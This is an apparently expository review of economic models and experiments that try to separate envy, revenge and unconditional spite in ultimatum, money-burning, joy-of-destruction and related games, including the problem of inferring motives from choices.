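The simplest way to allow for both motives is to let provocation lower the weight w that a person puts on the other's payoff. Charness and Rabin (2002) set out a two-player model of this kind, and Erlei (2004) used the same structure. As in the Fehr-Schmidt model, w starts at −α for someone who is behind and β for someone who is ahead. The extended model then subtracts θ, the strength of negative reciprocity, if the other party has misbehaved:

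- When behind, w = −α − θq
- When ahead, w = β − θq

Here q is 1 if the other has misbehaved and 0 otherwise. The table gives the weights for a person with α = 0.25, β = 0.25 and θ = 0.5.

| | Other has not misbehaved | Other has misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Person is behind | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Person is ahead | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Without provocation, this person is mildly hostile when behind and mildly generous when ahead. After provocation, they are hostile whether behind or ahead, because θ is larger than β. This hostility looks like unconditional spite to anyone who missed the provocation.

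Charness and Rabin also developed a fuller theory, in which a player's demerit depends on how far the player falls short of a standard of selfless behaviour. Fehr and Schmidt consider this theory almost impossible to use even for simple games, and Charness and Rabin use a version without reciprocity when they analyse the experimental evidence.

Whether θ counts as spite depends on whether people want the punishment for its own sake. De Quervain and colleagues (2004) looked for evidence in a trust game, where an investor hands over money and a trustee decides whether to return some of it. They scanned investors' brains as they decided whether to punish trustees who had abused their trust. Punishment was free in some trials, costly in others, and symbolic in a third condition, where it took nothing from the trustee.

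The dorsal striatum, a region that helps the brain process rewards, was more active when punishment actually took money from the trustee. Almost all investors punished as much as they could when it was free. Those whose striatum was most active in that condition spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it. This suggests that they expected satisfaction from punishing, as a taste for revenge would imply. But an investor whose trustee keeps the money usually ends up poorer than the trustee, so some of the satisfaction could have come from narrowing that gap.

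Erlei applied the extended model, with selfish, inequity-averse and altruistic types, to games from Charness and Rabin and from Goeree and Holt, and found that negative reciprocity played no significant role. His result shows that θ can be small in some games, but it doesn't explain why the refusal rate for the same 8/2 offer fell from 45% to 9%.

### Why refusals reveal only the sum of α and θ

Suppose a proposer who could have offered half of a sum worth 1 offers a share s below one half, and the responder regards this as misbehaviour. Accepting leaves the responder behind, so w = −(α + θ). The utility of accepting is

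(1 + α + θ)s − (α + θ)(1 − s) = s − (α + θ)(1 − 2s)

Refusing gives 0, so the responder refuses if

α + θ > s/(1 − 2s)

This is the earlier rule for an inequity-averse responder, with α + θ in place of α. If an observer makes many unkind offers and the responder refuses everything below 0.3 and accepts everything above it, the observer can conclude that α + θ = 0.75. The responder could be purely envious (α = 0.75, θ = 0), purely vengeful (α = 0, θ = 0.75) or anything in between. More offers would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate α from θ. In an ordinary ultimatum game, a low offer both puts the responder behind and shows that the proposer could have offered more, so α and θ always act together.

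The division between envy and vengeance matters once circumstances change. If the next proposer has no choice about the offer, the purely envious responder still insists on 0.3. One with α = 0.25 and θ = 0.5 accepts anything above 0.17, and a purely vengeful one accepts any positive amount. A negotiator who really has no choice could therefore settle for 0.2 with either of the last two by proving it. Falk and colleagues suggest that this is why politicians and business leaders so often say there is no alternative.

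α could even be negative, which would mean that the responder wishes the other well while behind. Cox and Sadiraj (2005), in *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences*, gave both members of each pair $10 and let one of them send money to the other anonymously. The experimenters tripled whatever the sender gave, so every dollar sent put the sender further behind. Of 30 senders, 19 gave something. In the linear model that takes a w above 0.25 when behind, or an α below −0.25. If someone like that refused an unkind 8/2 offer, which requires α + θ to exceed 1/3, their θ would have to be above 0.58. An observer who put the refusal down to envy would have the person's unprovoked feelings the wrong way round.

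Fehr and Schmidt doubt that such generosity extends far beyond dictator games, whose results depend heavily on small design details. They cite gift-exchange experiments, in which an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how much costly effort to exert. Each unit the worker spent on extra effort raised the total payoff by about five units, yet the employer earned more than the worker in under 2% of 480 choices. It remains unclear how many people have an α above zero when nobody has provoked them.

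To separate α from θ, an observer has to change the provocation while keeping the payoffs the same. Someone who rejects 8/2 when the proposer could have offered 5/5, but accepts it when the proposer had no choice, has an α below 1/3 and an α + θ above 1/3. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a teaching module, adds two dictator games as controls, partly to distinguish negative reciprocity from inequality aversion.

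Another approach is to see how far a provoked party takes its punishment. In the moonlighting game, if A takes 3 points, A has 15 and B has 9. B can then pay 3 to bring both of them down to 6. Envy gives B no reason to pay more than 3. In the extended model, B punishes past equality only if θ − β is above 0.5, so doing so is evidence of revenge or of some other hostility that lasts when B is ahead.

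In an experiment reported in 2000, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher also tried to remove envy from the ultimatum game itself. Proposers chose between 5/5 and 8/2. In the standard version, where a refusal left both players with nothing, 56% of responders refused 8/2. In the other version, a refusal cost each player 2, so refusing 8/2 left the responder with 0 and the proposer with 6. Inequity aversion gave responders no reason to refuse, because the gap stayed at 6, but 19% did. Fehr and Schmidt infer that roughly a third of the original refusals are consistent with a pure taste for punishment.

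That fraction may be too low, because the change also made revenge much less effective. In the standard version, a responder who gave up 2 cost the proposer 8, but in the other version the same sacrifice cost the proposer only 2. Some vengeful people would have given up 2 to cost the proposer 8 but not to cost the proposer 2.

The extended model can't explain the 19% either, whatever finite values α and θ take. If both payoffs fall by 2, utility falls by 2(1 − w) + 2w = 2 for any w. The responders who refused may have made mistakes, or they may have hated an unfair proposer enough to pay more than a dollar to take a dollar away. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model allows the second explanation, because its b can fall below −1.

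### Who decides what counts as misbehaviour

To estimate θ, an observer must first decide when q equals 1, and the models differ on this. Suppose a proposer offers 4 out of 10 when the only alternative was to offer nothing. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the offer is kind because it is above 2, the midpoint of the two possible offers. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, it is somewhat unkind to any responder with a positive ε, because the proposer still ends up with more than the responder. Charness and Rabin compare the offer with a selfless standard that all players share and the theorist must supply.

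A wrong value of q leads to a wrong estimate of α. Suppose a counterparty with α = 0.25 and θ = 0.5 takes an offer as an insult, while the observer thinks it was polite. The observer sets q to 0, sees refusals of everything below 0.3, and concludes that α is 0.75. The observer will overestimate how much the counterparty would demand from someone it did not resent. An experimenter controls the proposer's options and can tell the responder what they were, but in a real negotiation the counterparty may not know what the other side could have offered, and may assume that it could have offered more.

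Treating misbehaviour as all or nothing is also crude. Falk and colleagues note that criminal law distinguishes between harm done purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The chip experiment suggests that bargainers draw at least one of these distinctions, since they were more forgiving of proposers who did not know that an offer was unequal.

Standards may also differ from person to person. In Rotemberg's model, each responder expects a minimum level of altruism from a proposer. If the proposer seems to fall short, the responder's b drops to −1, and they refuse any offer below half. Refusing 0.4 therefore shows that the proposer has failed the responder's standard. In the extended model, the same refusal would imply that α + θ is above 2, so an observer could mistake an ordinary bargainer with demanding standards for an exceptionally hostile one.

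## Third view: some people want others to have less

On the third view, some people enter a negotiation already wanting the other side to get less. They want this even without an unequal outcome or an insult, though an insult may make them more hostile. If so, a refusal is partly evidence of the counterparty's character, which it will also bring to its next deal.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gave this idea a mathematical form. Each person has a coefficient a, between −1 and 1, that nobody else can see. Levine calls people with a positive a altruistic, those with an a of zero selfish and those with a negative a spiteful. A person's utility is their own payoff plus b times the other's payoff, where

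b = (a + λa′)/(1 + λ)

Here a′ is the person's belief about the other's coefficient, and λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much that belief matters. If λ is 0, people treat kind and hostile opponents alike, and if it is 1, they give the opponent's character as much weight as their own.

In kindness models, players compare an act with its alternatives, whereas players in Levine's model care whether their opponent is a nice person. Levine sees this as an advantage because the theorist does not have to decide what counts as fair in each game. In the ultimatum game, spiteful proposers demand more because they dislike giving money away and mind less if a refusal leaves the responder with nothing. A large demand is therefore a sign of spite. It lowers the responder's a′, which lowers b and makes a refusal more likely.

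### Fitting the ultimatum game

Levine used data from ultimatum games that Roth and colleagues had run in four countries, alongside their market game. He took only the last of ten rounds, when players had had time to learn, scaled the sums to $10 and sorted the 130 demands into three groups by size.

| Proposer's demand | Share of proposers | Share accepted | Type that makes the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
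| $5 | 28% | 100% | Altruistic |
| $6 | 52% | 82% | Middle |
| $7 | 20% | 65% | Spiteful |

The last column gives Levine's interpretation. He assumed that the population contains three types and that each makes a different demand, so 28% are altruists, 52% are the middle type and 20% are spiteful. Responders come from the same population. If only the spiteful type refuses a $6 demand, 80% of responders accept it, close to the observed 82%. The 65% who accept a $7 demand must be all the altruists and about 71% of the middle type. The middle type must therefore be indifferent between accepting and refusing $7, since some do each.

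Levine first tried the model with λ = 0, and it failed. A responder facing a $7 demand gets 3 + 7b from accepting and 0 from refusing, so indifference requires a b of −3/7, or about −0.43. With λ = 0, the middle type has this same b toward everyone, including the people they make offers to. They would value a $7 demand at 0.65 × (7 − 0.43 × 3) = 3.71 and a $6 demand at 0.80 × (6 − 0.43 × 4) = 3.43, so they should demand $7, but the middle type demands $6. The spite inferred from refusals is too strong to explain such modest demands.

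A positive λ removes the contradiction, because the middle type can be mildly hostile in general and much more hostile to someone who has just demanded $7. Levine found that the data restrict λ to between 0.22 and 0.58, the middle type's a to between −0.30 and −0.10, and the spiteful type's a to below −0.73. He chose λ = 0.45, a = −0.22 for the middle type and a = −0.9 for the spiteful type, all from the middle of the workable range. The ultimatum data barely constrain the altruists' a, so he took their value of 0.29 from another game. The table gives the b that these numbers imply when each person knows the other's type.

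| | Towards an altruist | Towards the middle type | Towards a spiteful person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist (a = 0.29) | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Middle type (a = −0.22) | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful person (a = −0.9) | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

Only the spiteful type is strongly hostile to everyone. A b of −0.9 corresponds to a w of −9, far outside the range that Fehr and Charness allow. Levine found it surprising that a fifth of the population would be so negative.

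At this stage he had only fitted parameters to data, and he had enough freedom in choosing them to match three demands and three acceptance rates. He matched frequencies and did not follow individuals, so the fit doesn't confirm that the people who demand $7 are the same kind of people as those who refuse $6.

Levine shows that the same parameters also allow an equilibrium in which every type demands $7 and another in which every type demands $8. Only spiteful responders refuse in either case. The demand would then reveal nothing about the proposer's character. To infer spite from a large demand, an observer therefore needs to know which equilibrium the players are in, as well as how common spite is.

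### Testing the numbers on other games

Levine's main test was the centipede game, which McKelvey and Palfrey studied in 1992. Two players take turns to grab or pass. Whoever grabs gets 80% of the pot and the other gets 20%, and each pass doubles the pot. The game lasts at most four moves. On the last, the second player can grab $3.20 and leave the first 80 cents, or pass and get $1.60 while the first gets $6.40. If both players are selfish and know it, the first player grabs at once, but only 8% did so.

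Of the second players who reached the last move, 18% passed and so gave money away. Levine used this figure to set the altruists' coefficient. Since fewer people passed than the 28% he counted as altruists, he assumed that altruists were indifferent, which means 3.20 + 0.80a = 1.60 + 6.40a, or a = 0.29. This left him no free parameters to explain the earlier moves.

The predictions came close. At the first player's second move, the model predicts that altruists pass and the others grab, and 25% of players passed. At the second player's first move, about half of the players grabbed. The middle type should have been indifferent there, but Levine calculates that they would have gained 9 cents by passing. To compare models, he calculated how much utility players lost by not making the best choice for their type. He puts the average loss at 1.5 cents per player per game, although the losses he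 lists for the separate moves add up to about 2.2 cents. For the model with selfish players, the average loss is 14.5 cents.

The test supports the model as a whole more than it supports the figure of −0.9. At the first move, even the spiteful type should pass, because passing will probably make them richer, and so should a selfish player facing these opponents. Hostility matters more at the second player's first move. Grabbing there cost an expected 38 cents, so a selfish player would not have done it, but a player who dislikes enriching the other has some reason to.

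The model did less well in a public goods experiment by Isaac and Walker (1988). For each version of the game, Levine calculated how altruistic a person had to be to contribute.

| Return per unit to each member | Group size | Lowest a at which a person contributes | Share contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.13 (nobody) | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.38 | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.17 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.06 | 24% |

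The overall contributions are consistent with a population that is 28% altruists. But the model predicts that contributions would be highest in the last version, which they weren't, and that people would give all or nothing, whereas most contributors gave part of their money. The same people also played together repeatedly, so they could have learned about each other or tried to build reputations.

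Two other results count against the model. It wrongly predicts that nobody gives anything in the dictator game, because it assumes that no one values another's dollar as much as their own. And when Van Huyck and colleagues let people in groups of four act spitefully in a one-shot public goods game, very few did. Levine takes the second result as a sign that people also retaliate against bad behaviour itself, not just against the character it reveals.

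### Rotemberg's milder alternative

Levine's numbers imply widespread hostility towards strangers. People who know nothing about an opponent assume the population average, an a of −0.21, which gives the spiteful type a b of −0.69 and the middle type a b of −0.22. A fifth of people would then pay up to 69 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 72% would pay up to 22 cents. Rotemberg objects that if so many people felt like this, there would be massive vandalism, because the police cannot be everywhere. He gives the amounts as over 95 and over 25 cents, apparently because he leaves out the division by 1 + λ, but his objection also applies to the lower figures.

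Rotemberg also cites Charness and Rabin (2002), who found that 73% of subjects would give up 100 units so that another person could gain 400. That choice requires a b above 0.25, but even Levine's altruists have a b of only 0.13 towards an average stranger. Rotemberg makes the same objection to an estimate by Costa-Gomes and Zauner (2001), who fitted a model of unconditional spite to data from ultimatum games in the United States and got a b of −0.54.

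In Rotemberg's own model, people are mildly altruistic and turn hostile only when someone falls short of their minimum standard of altruism. They assume the other person meets that standard unless the evidence against it is strong. In Levine's model, b falls gradually as the other's apparent character worsens, whereas in Rotemberg's it drops suddenly, as in road rage. The sudden drop lets him explain frequent refusals without assuming that anyone is hostile beforehand. In his main example, the minimum standards range from no altruism to valuing another's dollar at 20 cents.

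Rotemberg's model needs a different assumption to fit the data. A proposer can always secure half the money by offering half. If people are neutral about risk, only a spiteful proposer would offer nothing while expecting a refusal more than half the time, and every responder would refuse a zero offer from a spiteful proposer. The model therefore predicts that responders accept at least half of all zero offers. Rotemberg cites estimates of 33% and 15% for the actual rate. To lower the prediction, he assumes that proposers enjoy small gambles, though he admits the evidence for this is mixed.

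The two models' predictions differ most clearly for people whom nobody has provoked. Levine predicts that at least 20% of players would pay a modest amount to take money from a passive stranger. In Rotemberg's model nobody would, since a passive stranger has given no sign of selfishness.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, let people pay to reduce each other's incomes. Their main sample was 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four at Warwick University. The subjects first earned money by betting. Two in each group got extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet, which left them with about £11 on average against £6 for the others. Everyone could then "burn" the others' money at a price of 2 to 25 pence per pound, and nobody could gain financially by doing so.

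Of the subjects, 62.5% burned some money, and the average subject lost almost half of their earnings. Confusion does not seem to be the reason, because the share who burned was virtually the same among those who had clearly understood the instructions. A higher price did not make people less likely to burn, although they burned less at the highest price. Zizzo and Oswald note that Levine's distribution of types would allow up to 86% of subjects to burn, while two rival distributions would allow at most 34.5% and 7%.

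Most of the burning looks like envy or resentment of an unfair advantage. Richer subjects lost more, and 81% of the poorer burners burned more money from richer subjects than from less rich ones. Disadvantaged subjects targeted the unearned gifts much more than the betting gains. The best candidates for unconditional spite are the 15% of advantaged burners who burned at least as much of the poorer subjects' money as of the other rich subject's. But advantaged subjects could expect the others to burn their money, and one wrote in a questionnaire that he had burned theirs first for that reason.

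In a follow-up, *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo carried out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random after everyone had decided. A player whose burning took effect therefore could not lose money to the others. Almost half of the subjects still burned money, so expected losses cannot explain most of the burning. Three in four again took most from the richest, which fits envy.

### Destruction between equals

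An experimenter can rule out envy by giving both sides the same amount. In the joy-of-destruction game in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) made earnings equal on average. Forty Dutch students, each with the same anonymous partner throughout, earned money by evaluating one to three magazine advertisements per round. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of their partner's earnings, at no cost or gain to themselves.

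In the open version, partners saw exactly what the other had done, and students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In the hidden version, the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, so a victim usually could not tell who was responsible. Students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions in this version, with no downward trend. Destruction rose sharply in the final round of both versions, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Abbink and Sadrieh conclude that people in the open version held back out of fear rather than kindness.

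Envy explains little of this. Students with one advertisement to evaluate had a two-thirds chance of being poorer than their partner, while those with three were probably richer, yet in the hidden version the two groups destroyed similar amounts, 14 cents and 12.6 cents respectively. Boredom is also an unlikely explanation, because evaluating the advertisements took up most of the session. And students in the hidden version did not destroy more after suffering heavier losses, as they would have if they were taking revenge. But because destruction was free, even the slightest dislike of the partner's gain would be enough to cause it. The results can therefore show that w is below zero, but not how far below.

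*The moral costs of nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) describes a one-shot game in which two players with equal amounts of money chose at the same time whether to pay to reduce the other's money. In one version, a random event might destroy the money anyway, which hid the players' choices. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such games, each unit spent destroyed five, and 25.8% of players chose to destroy in the hidden version, compared with 10% in the open one.

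If one of two equal players pays 1 to destroy 5 of the other's money, and the other does nothing, the first ends up 4 ahead. This choice requires a w below −0.25 when ahead, which the Fehr-Schmidt model does not allow. But a player who expects an attack may destroy out of envy. In the open version, doing nothing would leave that player 4 behind, having lost 5 while the attacker paid 1. Destroying 5 as well costs 1 more and makes the two equal again. An envious player would do this with any α above 0.25, and 70% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution have such an α. Two people with no spite could therefore destroy each other's money because each expects the other to.

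Jeon and Mago report that 56.3% of the players who destroyed in the hidden version expected the other player to destroy, as did 85.7% in the open version. Those who destroyed without expecting this made up about 11% of all players in the hidden version and between 1% and 2% in the open one. These figures may understate spite, because spiteful people may expect others to be like themselves, or overstate it, because a player can act on a mere suspicion of attack.

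Prediger and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison among livestock farmers in southern Namibia. Of those who did not expect to lose money to the other player, 22% paid to destroy in areas with poor grazing and 7% in areas with better grazing. The researchers attribute the difference to long exposure to scarcity and competition.

### Victims who cannot strike back

Experimenters can also remove the threat of attack by letting only one player destroy. The experiments of this kind that Jeon and Mago review produced conflicting results.

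| Experiment | Only one player can destroy | Both can |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink and de Haan (2014) | 0% | 77.8% |
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013) | 4% | About half |
| Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) | 11% | – |
| Kessler and colleagues (2012) | 15.5% | – |

The first two are first-strike games, in which destroying the other player's money also prevents an attack. A selfish player who fears an attack therefore has a reason to strike, unlike in the joy-of-destruction game. When Simunovic and colleagues let players defend themselves, most of those who had struck first chose defence instead.

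All four rates are below the 20% that Levine predicted. The experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues is the hardest for his model to explain, because destruction was free. Under his parameters, 72% of people have a negative b towards an average stranger and should have destroyed. Even the 11% who did may not all be spiteful, since the players in that treatment did not know the other player's income and may have imagined someone richer. Rotemberg's model predicts too little harm, because it rules out any that is unprovoked.

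Boredom may account for some of the destruction. Müller and colleagues (2022) found that people destroyed significantly less when they had something else to do. When the experimenters described the money as the group's common property, destruction fell almost to zero, so at least some people who destroy are easily deterred.

Spiteful choices also depend on who will know about them. In a study of over 10,000 people, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that the rate of such choices rose from roughly 4% to 13% when individuals decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to them. The rate fell markedly when people could observe the choice or when group members had to justify it to each other. A negotiating team may therefore do harm that few of its members would do alone, and a counterparty's good behaviour in the open is weak evidence that it has no spite.

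*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies and found that people destroyed money in about 30% of cases. That figure includes games with unequal incomes and games in which players retaliate, so it is not an estimate of how many people are spiteful. In vendetta games, where one theft can start a feud, the rate was 60%. Across money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do it, unlike in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment.

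The third view implies that the same people are spiteful in every situation, but few of these studies show whether they are. Prediger and colleagues found that 16% of those who destroyed money had also made above-median contributions to a public good. One possible explanation, which Jeon and Mago mention, is that some people enjoy influencing what others get, whether they help or harm them.

### Punishing cooperators and bidding to hurt

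In public goods games, some people pay to punish members who have contributed. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied this antisocial punishment. Radulović and Mojašević link it to spiteful preferences because the punishers pay to harm others no matter how cooperative they have been. A free rider who punishes a contributor already has more than the contributor, so envy cannot be the motive. Fehr and Schmidt had thought that only people with an implausibly strong taste for being ahead would do this.

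Revenge is harder to exclude. In a repeated game, a free rider may be retaliating against contributors who punished them earlier, or may expect to be punished and act first. Jeon and Mago also cite studies in which antisocial punishment helps people gain status, which would make it strategic. Karakostas and colleagues left games with a single punishment stage out of their analysis because the motives are unclear. For example, someone who punishes an average contributor may hope that person will give more next time.

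In a second-price auction, a bidder can sometimes hurt a rival at no cost. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding more than the item is worth to you cannot increase your profit, but it can reduce the winner's. Suppose an item is worth 6 to you and 10 to your only rival, and you expect the rival to bid 10. If they do, raising your bid from 6 to 9 cuts their profit from 4 to 1 and costs you nothing. But if they bid between 6 and 9, you win and pay more than the item is worth to you.

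According to Radulović and Mojašević, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) found that roughly 25% of participants in a bidding game behaved spitefully. Envy fits this behavior well, because the loser ends up with nothing while the winner makes a profit. Expected attack is not an obvious motive, since a losing bidder has no profit for others to reduce. Mistakes also fit, and Karakostas and colleagues excluded second-price auctions because they found no clear rule for separating spiteful bids from ordinary overbidding. People also bid too much because they enjoy winning, or because they think a higher bid improves their chances at little cost. An observer would need to know what the bidder believed about the rival's bid to tell these motives apart. A spiteful bidder who is sure of losing raises the bid to just below the rival's, while someone who wants to win tries to exceed it.

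## Fourth view: choices alone do not reveal the motive

A low offer in a bargain, like a high bid in an auction, is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on what the person expected the other side to do. On the fourth view, this problem applies to choices in general, because they come from a mixture of wants, expectations, habits and mistakes, and someone who sees only the choices cannot tell how much each contributed. Halevy and Peters accept part of this argument in *Other-Regarding Preferences*. They note that rival theories of concern for others can all fit the results of many experiments if the analyst picks suitable preferences and beliefs, and they look for new experiments that could separate the theories.

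### What the proposer expects

Suppose a proposer offers 2 out of 10 when an offer of 5 is certain to be accepted. If half of all responders accept 2, the low offer earns the proposer 4 on average and the responder 1. A proposer who knows this, and whose utility is their own payoff plus b times the responder's, prefers the low offer only if 4 + b is greater than 5 + 5b, so b must be below −0.25. Spite could therefore explain the offer, but a selfish proposer would also make it if they wrongly thought that 70% of responders accept 2, because they would expect to earn 5.6.

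Manski (2002), in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games*, raised this problem for experiments in which one player proposes and another responds. As Bellemare and colleagues describe his argument, choices generally do not contain enough information to identify both preferences and expectations, so researchers have to assume one to estimate the other. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that proposers know the true acceptance rates. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that this is odd when the aim is to learn what types of people there are, because the subjects would already have to know what the researcher is trying to find out. Without the assumption, the paper's method gives only upper and lower bounds on how common each type is, though the bounds are informative. Castillo, Cross and Freer add that many tests of rational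 choice in strategic settings also assume equilibrium, so people could fail such a test because they did not choose rationally or because they were not in equilibrium.

Refusals suffer less from this problem. A responder in the Fehr-Schmidt model knows both payoffs and has nothing to predict. In the kindness models and in Levine's, however, the responder's decision depends on beliefs about the proposer, so the same problem arises.

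Bellemare and colleagues responded to Manski by asking proposers what they expected. In March 2004 they ran the ultimatum game over the internet with members of a panel of about 2,000 Dutch households, and analysed the decisions of 377 proposers and 335 responders. Proposers had €10 to divide and eight possible offers, from nothing to the whole sum. The researchers left out the equal split, so the fairest offers were €4.50 and €5.50. Responders stated in advance which offers they would accept. After making an offer, proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight.

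In the model that Bellemare and colleagues fitted to these data, a proposer multiplies the utility of each offer by their own estimate of the chance that it will be accepted, and usually picks the offer with the highest result. Envy and guilt vary with age, education, income and other characteristics, and also between people who share the same recorded characteristics. The model also allows proposers who are optimistic about acceptance to have different preferences from those who are pessimistic.

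The proposers' estimates were often far from the true acceptance rates. To see how much these errors mattered, the researchers fitted a second version of the model, which assumed that every proposer knew the true rates. They then used both versions to predict gifts in a dictator game that other members of the panel had played. They had not used data from that game to fit either version.

| Gift in the dictator game | Actual | Predicted from stated expectations | Predicted from rational expectations |
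|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 7% | 67% |
| €4.50 | 51% | 44% | Almost none |

With the wrong expectations, the model misclassified generous people as selfish people who feared refusal. The choice of version also changed the estimate of envy. The estimated dislike of being behind rose less than proportionally with the gap only when the researchers used stated expectations.

Their simulations also show that the same offer can have different causes. Young, highly educated men without jobs offered nearly equal splits mainly because they expected responders to reject lower offers, while older, less educated men did so because they disliked getting more than the responder.

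Stated expectations also have problems. Proposers predicted fewer acceptances when asked about accepting than when asked about refusing, so the researchers had to assume that the true expectation lay in between. It is also unclear how expectations relate to envy. The text of the 2008 paper reports that optimists were less envious, but its table of estimates gives a positive correlation between optimism and envy. *Actions and Beliefs* (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2006), an earlier version of the study, also gives a positive correlation.

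Caution can also explain generous offers. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) includes attitudes to risk among the possible reasons for an equal offer. Suppose a selfish proposer thinks that 70% of responders accept 2 out of 10 and that all accept 5. A risk-neutral proposer prefers the low offer, which has an expected payoff of 5.6 against 5 for the equal split. If the proposer's utility is the square root of the money, the low offer is worth 0.7 × √8 = 1.98 and the equal split √5 = 2.24, so the proposer offers half. An analyst who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that β was above 0.14. Caution can also hide spite, since a hostile proposer may offer half to avoid ending up with nothing.

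Bellemare and colleagues did not model risk aversion separately. But if it had caused most of the generous offers in their ultimatum game, their model should have overestimated gifts in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse. The model predicted slightly too many gifts of €5.50 and slightly too few of €4.50, so a large error of this kind is unlikely. Risk aversion also cannot explain refusals, because a responder chooses between two certain outcomes.

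### Slow learning and mistakes

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) explained refusals without assuming that anyone cares what others get. In their account, people arrive with habits from elsewhere and drift towards whatever earns them more. Responders learn more slowly than proposers because their mistakes cost them less.

For example, suppose that half of responders refuse an offer of 2 out of 10, and that one proposer in 20 still makes it. A proposer who offers 2 earns 4 on average and could earn 5 by offering half, so the mistake costs 1 per game. A responder who refuses such offers receives one only once in 20 games, so the mistake costs 0.1 per game. Proposers therefore stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them, and responders then have almost no chance to learn.

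On this account, responders are slowly learning to take the money, so experience should at least not make them more likely to reject low offers. But Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, cites Cooper and Dutcher's (2011) analysis of many experiments in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. Responders became less willing to accept low offers over time. In a similar experiment, Avrahami and colleagues (2010) found that offers and demands quickly converged on an equal split. Capraro compares this to learning a norm.

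Mistakes can also be random. Random-utility models allow for this by making the better option more likely without making it certain. In the most common version, the logit model, a responder who gets utility U from accepting and 0 from refusing will refuse with probability

1 / (1 + exp(U/λ))

where exp is the exponential function and λ (lambda, unrelated to the λ in Levine's model) measures the noise. When λ is close to 0, the responder almost always picks the better option, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random.

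Noise can explain refusals that might otherwise be attributed to envy. Suppose a group of similar responders refuses an offer of 2 out of 10 in 40% of cases. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to the responder. Every row of the table fits that refusal rate equally well.

| Noise (λ) | Envy (α) | Predicted refusals of 5 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1% |
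| 2 | 0.20 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 22% |
| 4.93 | 0 | 27% |

An analyst who assumes that people make few mistakes will infer considerable envy from their choices, while one who assumes many mistakes will infer that people care only about money but choose carelessly. The last column shows how to decide between these explanations. Envy gives nobody a reason to refuse an equal split, so such refusals indicate how often people make mistakes.

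Noise alone cannot explain the Dutch refusals. A selfish responder in the logit model refuses a positive offer less than half the time, however large λ is, but about 85% of the Dutch responders refused €1.50 and 68% refused €3. Random mistakes should also produce erratic answers, such as accepting €3, refusing €4.50 and accepting €5.50, but only 13 of the 335 responders showed no systematic pattern.

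Systematic mistakes are harder to dismiss. In the same experiment, 43% of responders accepted only a middle range of offers, and about a third refused €7, which would have left the proposer with €3. That refusal requires a β above 1.75, well over the Fehr-Schmidt limit of 1. Spite cannot explain refusing more than half either. Bellemare and colleagues cite a study that attributes such refusals partly to worries about losing face and partly to a belief that high offers are unlikely. Someone who never expects to be offered €7 has little reason to think hard about the answer. The model has no parameter for such carelessness, so under it these responders appear to strongly dislike being ahead.

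### Habits and moral rules

In daily life, refusing a low offer is often profitable because other people hear about it. Turning down 2 costs the responder 2, but if the next proposer learns of the refusal and offers 5 instead of 2, the responder gains 3. Capraro cites a model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in which fair offers evolve among selfish individuals if proposers can find out what responders have refused. People who are used to such situations might keep refusing low offers in an anonymous experiment, where they have no reputation to protect. Their refusals would then be strategic punishment carried over by habit.

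Fehr and Fischbacher reply that most people understand the difference between a single encounter and a repeated one. This does not fully answer the objection, since people can understand the difference and still act out of habit. Evidence on timing gives the habit account some support. Capraro reports that Grimm and Mengel (2011) found that responders refused fewer low offers after a forced delay, and that Sutter and colleagues (2013) found that they refused more under time pressure. A habit that people can override on reflection would produce this pattern, but so would anger that cools. Capraro thinks time pressure strengthens both inequity aversion and spite.

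Evolution may also have turned the strategy into a taste for punishing. If people enjoy punishing because toughness helped their ancestors, reputation explains where the taste came from, but they still punish for its own sake and would count as spiteful under Macé and colleagues' definition. The only alternatives to spite are unthinking habit and a real hope of future gain.

Some people may refuse an offer because they think refusing is right. In a survey, Capraro found that 92% of 177 people thought the morally right offer was half, and 72% of 176 thought the right minimum to demand was half. He then tested whether such opinions affect what people do. Participants played the ultimatum game and also a trade-off game, in which they chose between 13 cents for each of three people and an unequal division of 15 for themselves, 23 for a second person and 13 for a third. Capraro labelled the equal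 division the "nice" choice for some participants and the unequal division the "nice" choice for others. People who want to do the right thing should follow the label, while inequity-averse or spiteful people should choose the equal division whatever the label.

Capraro concluded that moral preferences have no causal effect on behaviour in the ultimatum game, and that inequity aversion best explains high demands. But he also reports that when Eriksson and colleagues (2017) described refusing as "payoff reduction", people refused less often and judged the act more harshly. Moral judgement may therefore reduce refusals even if it does not cause them.

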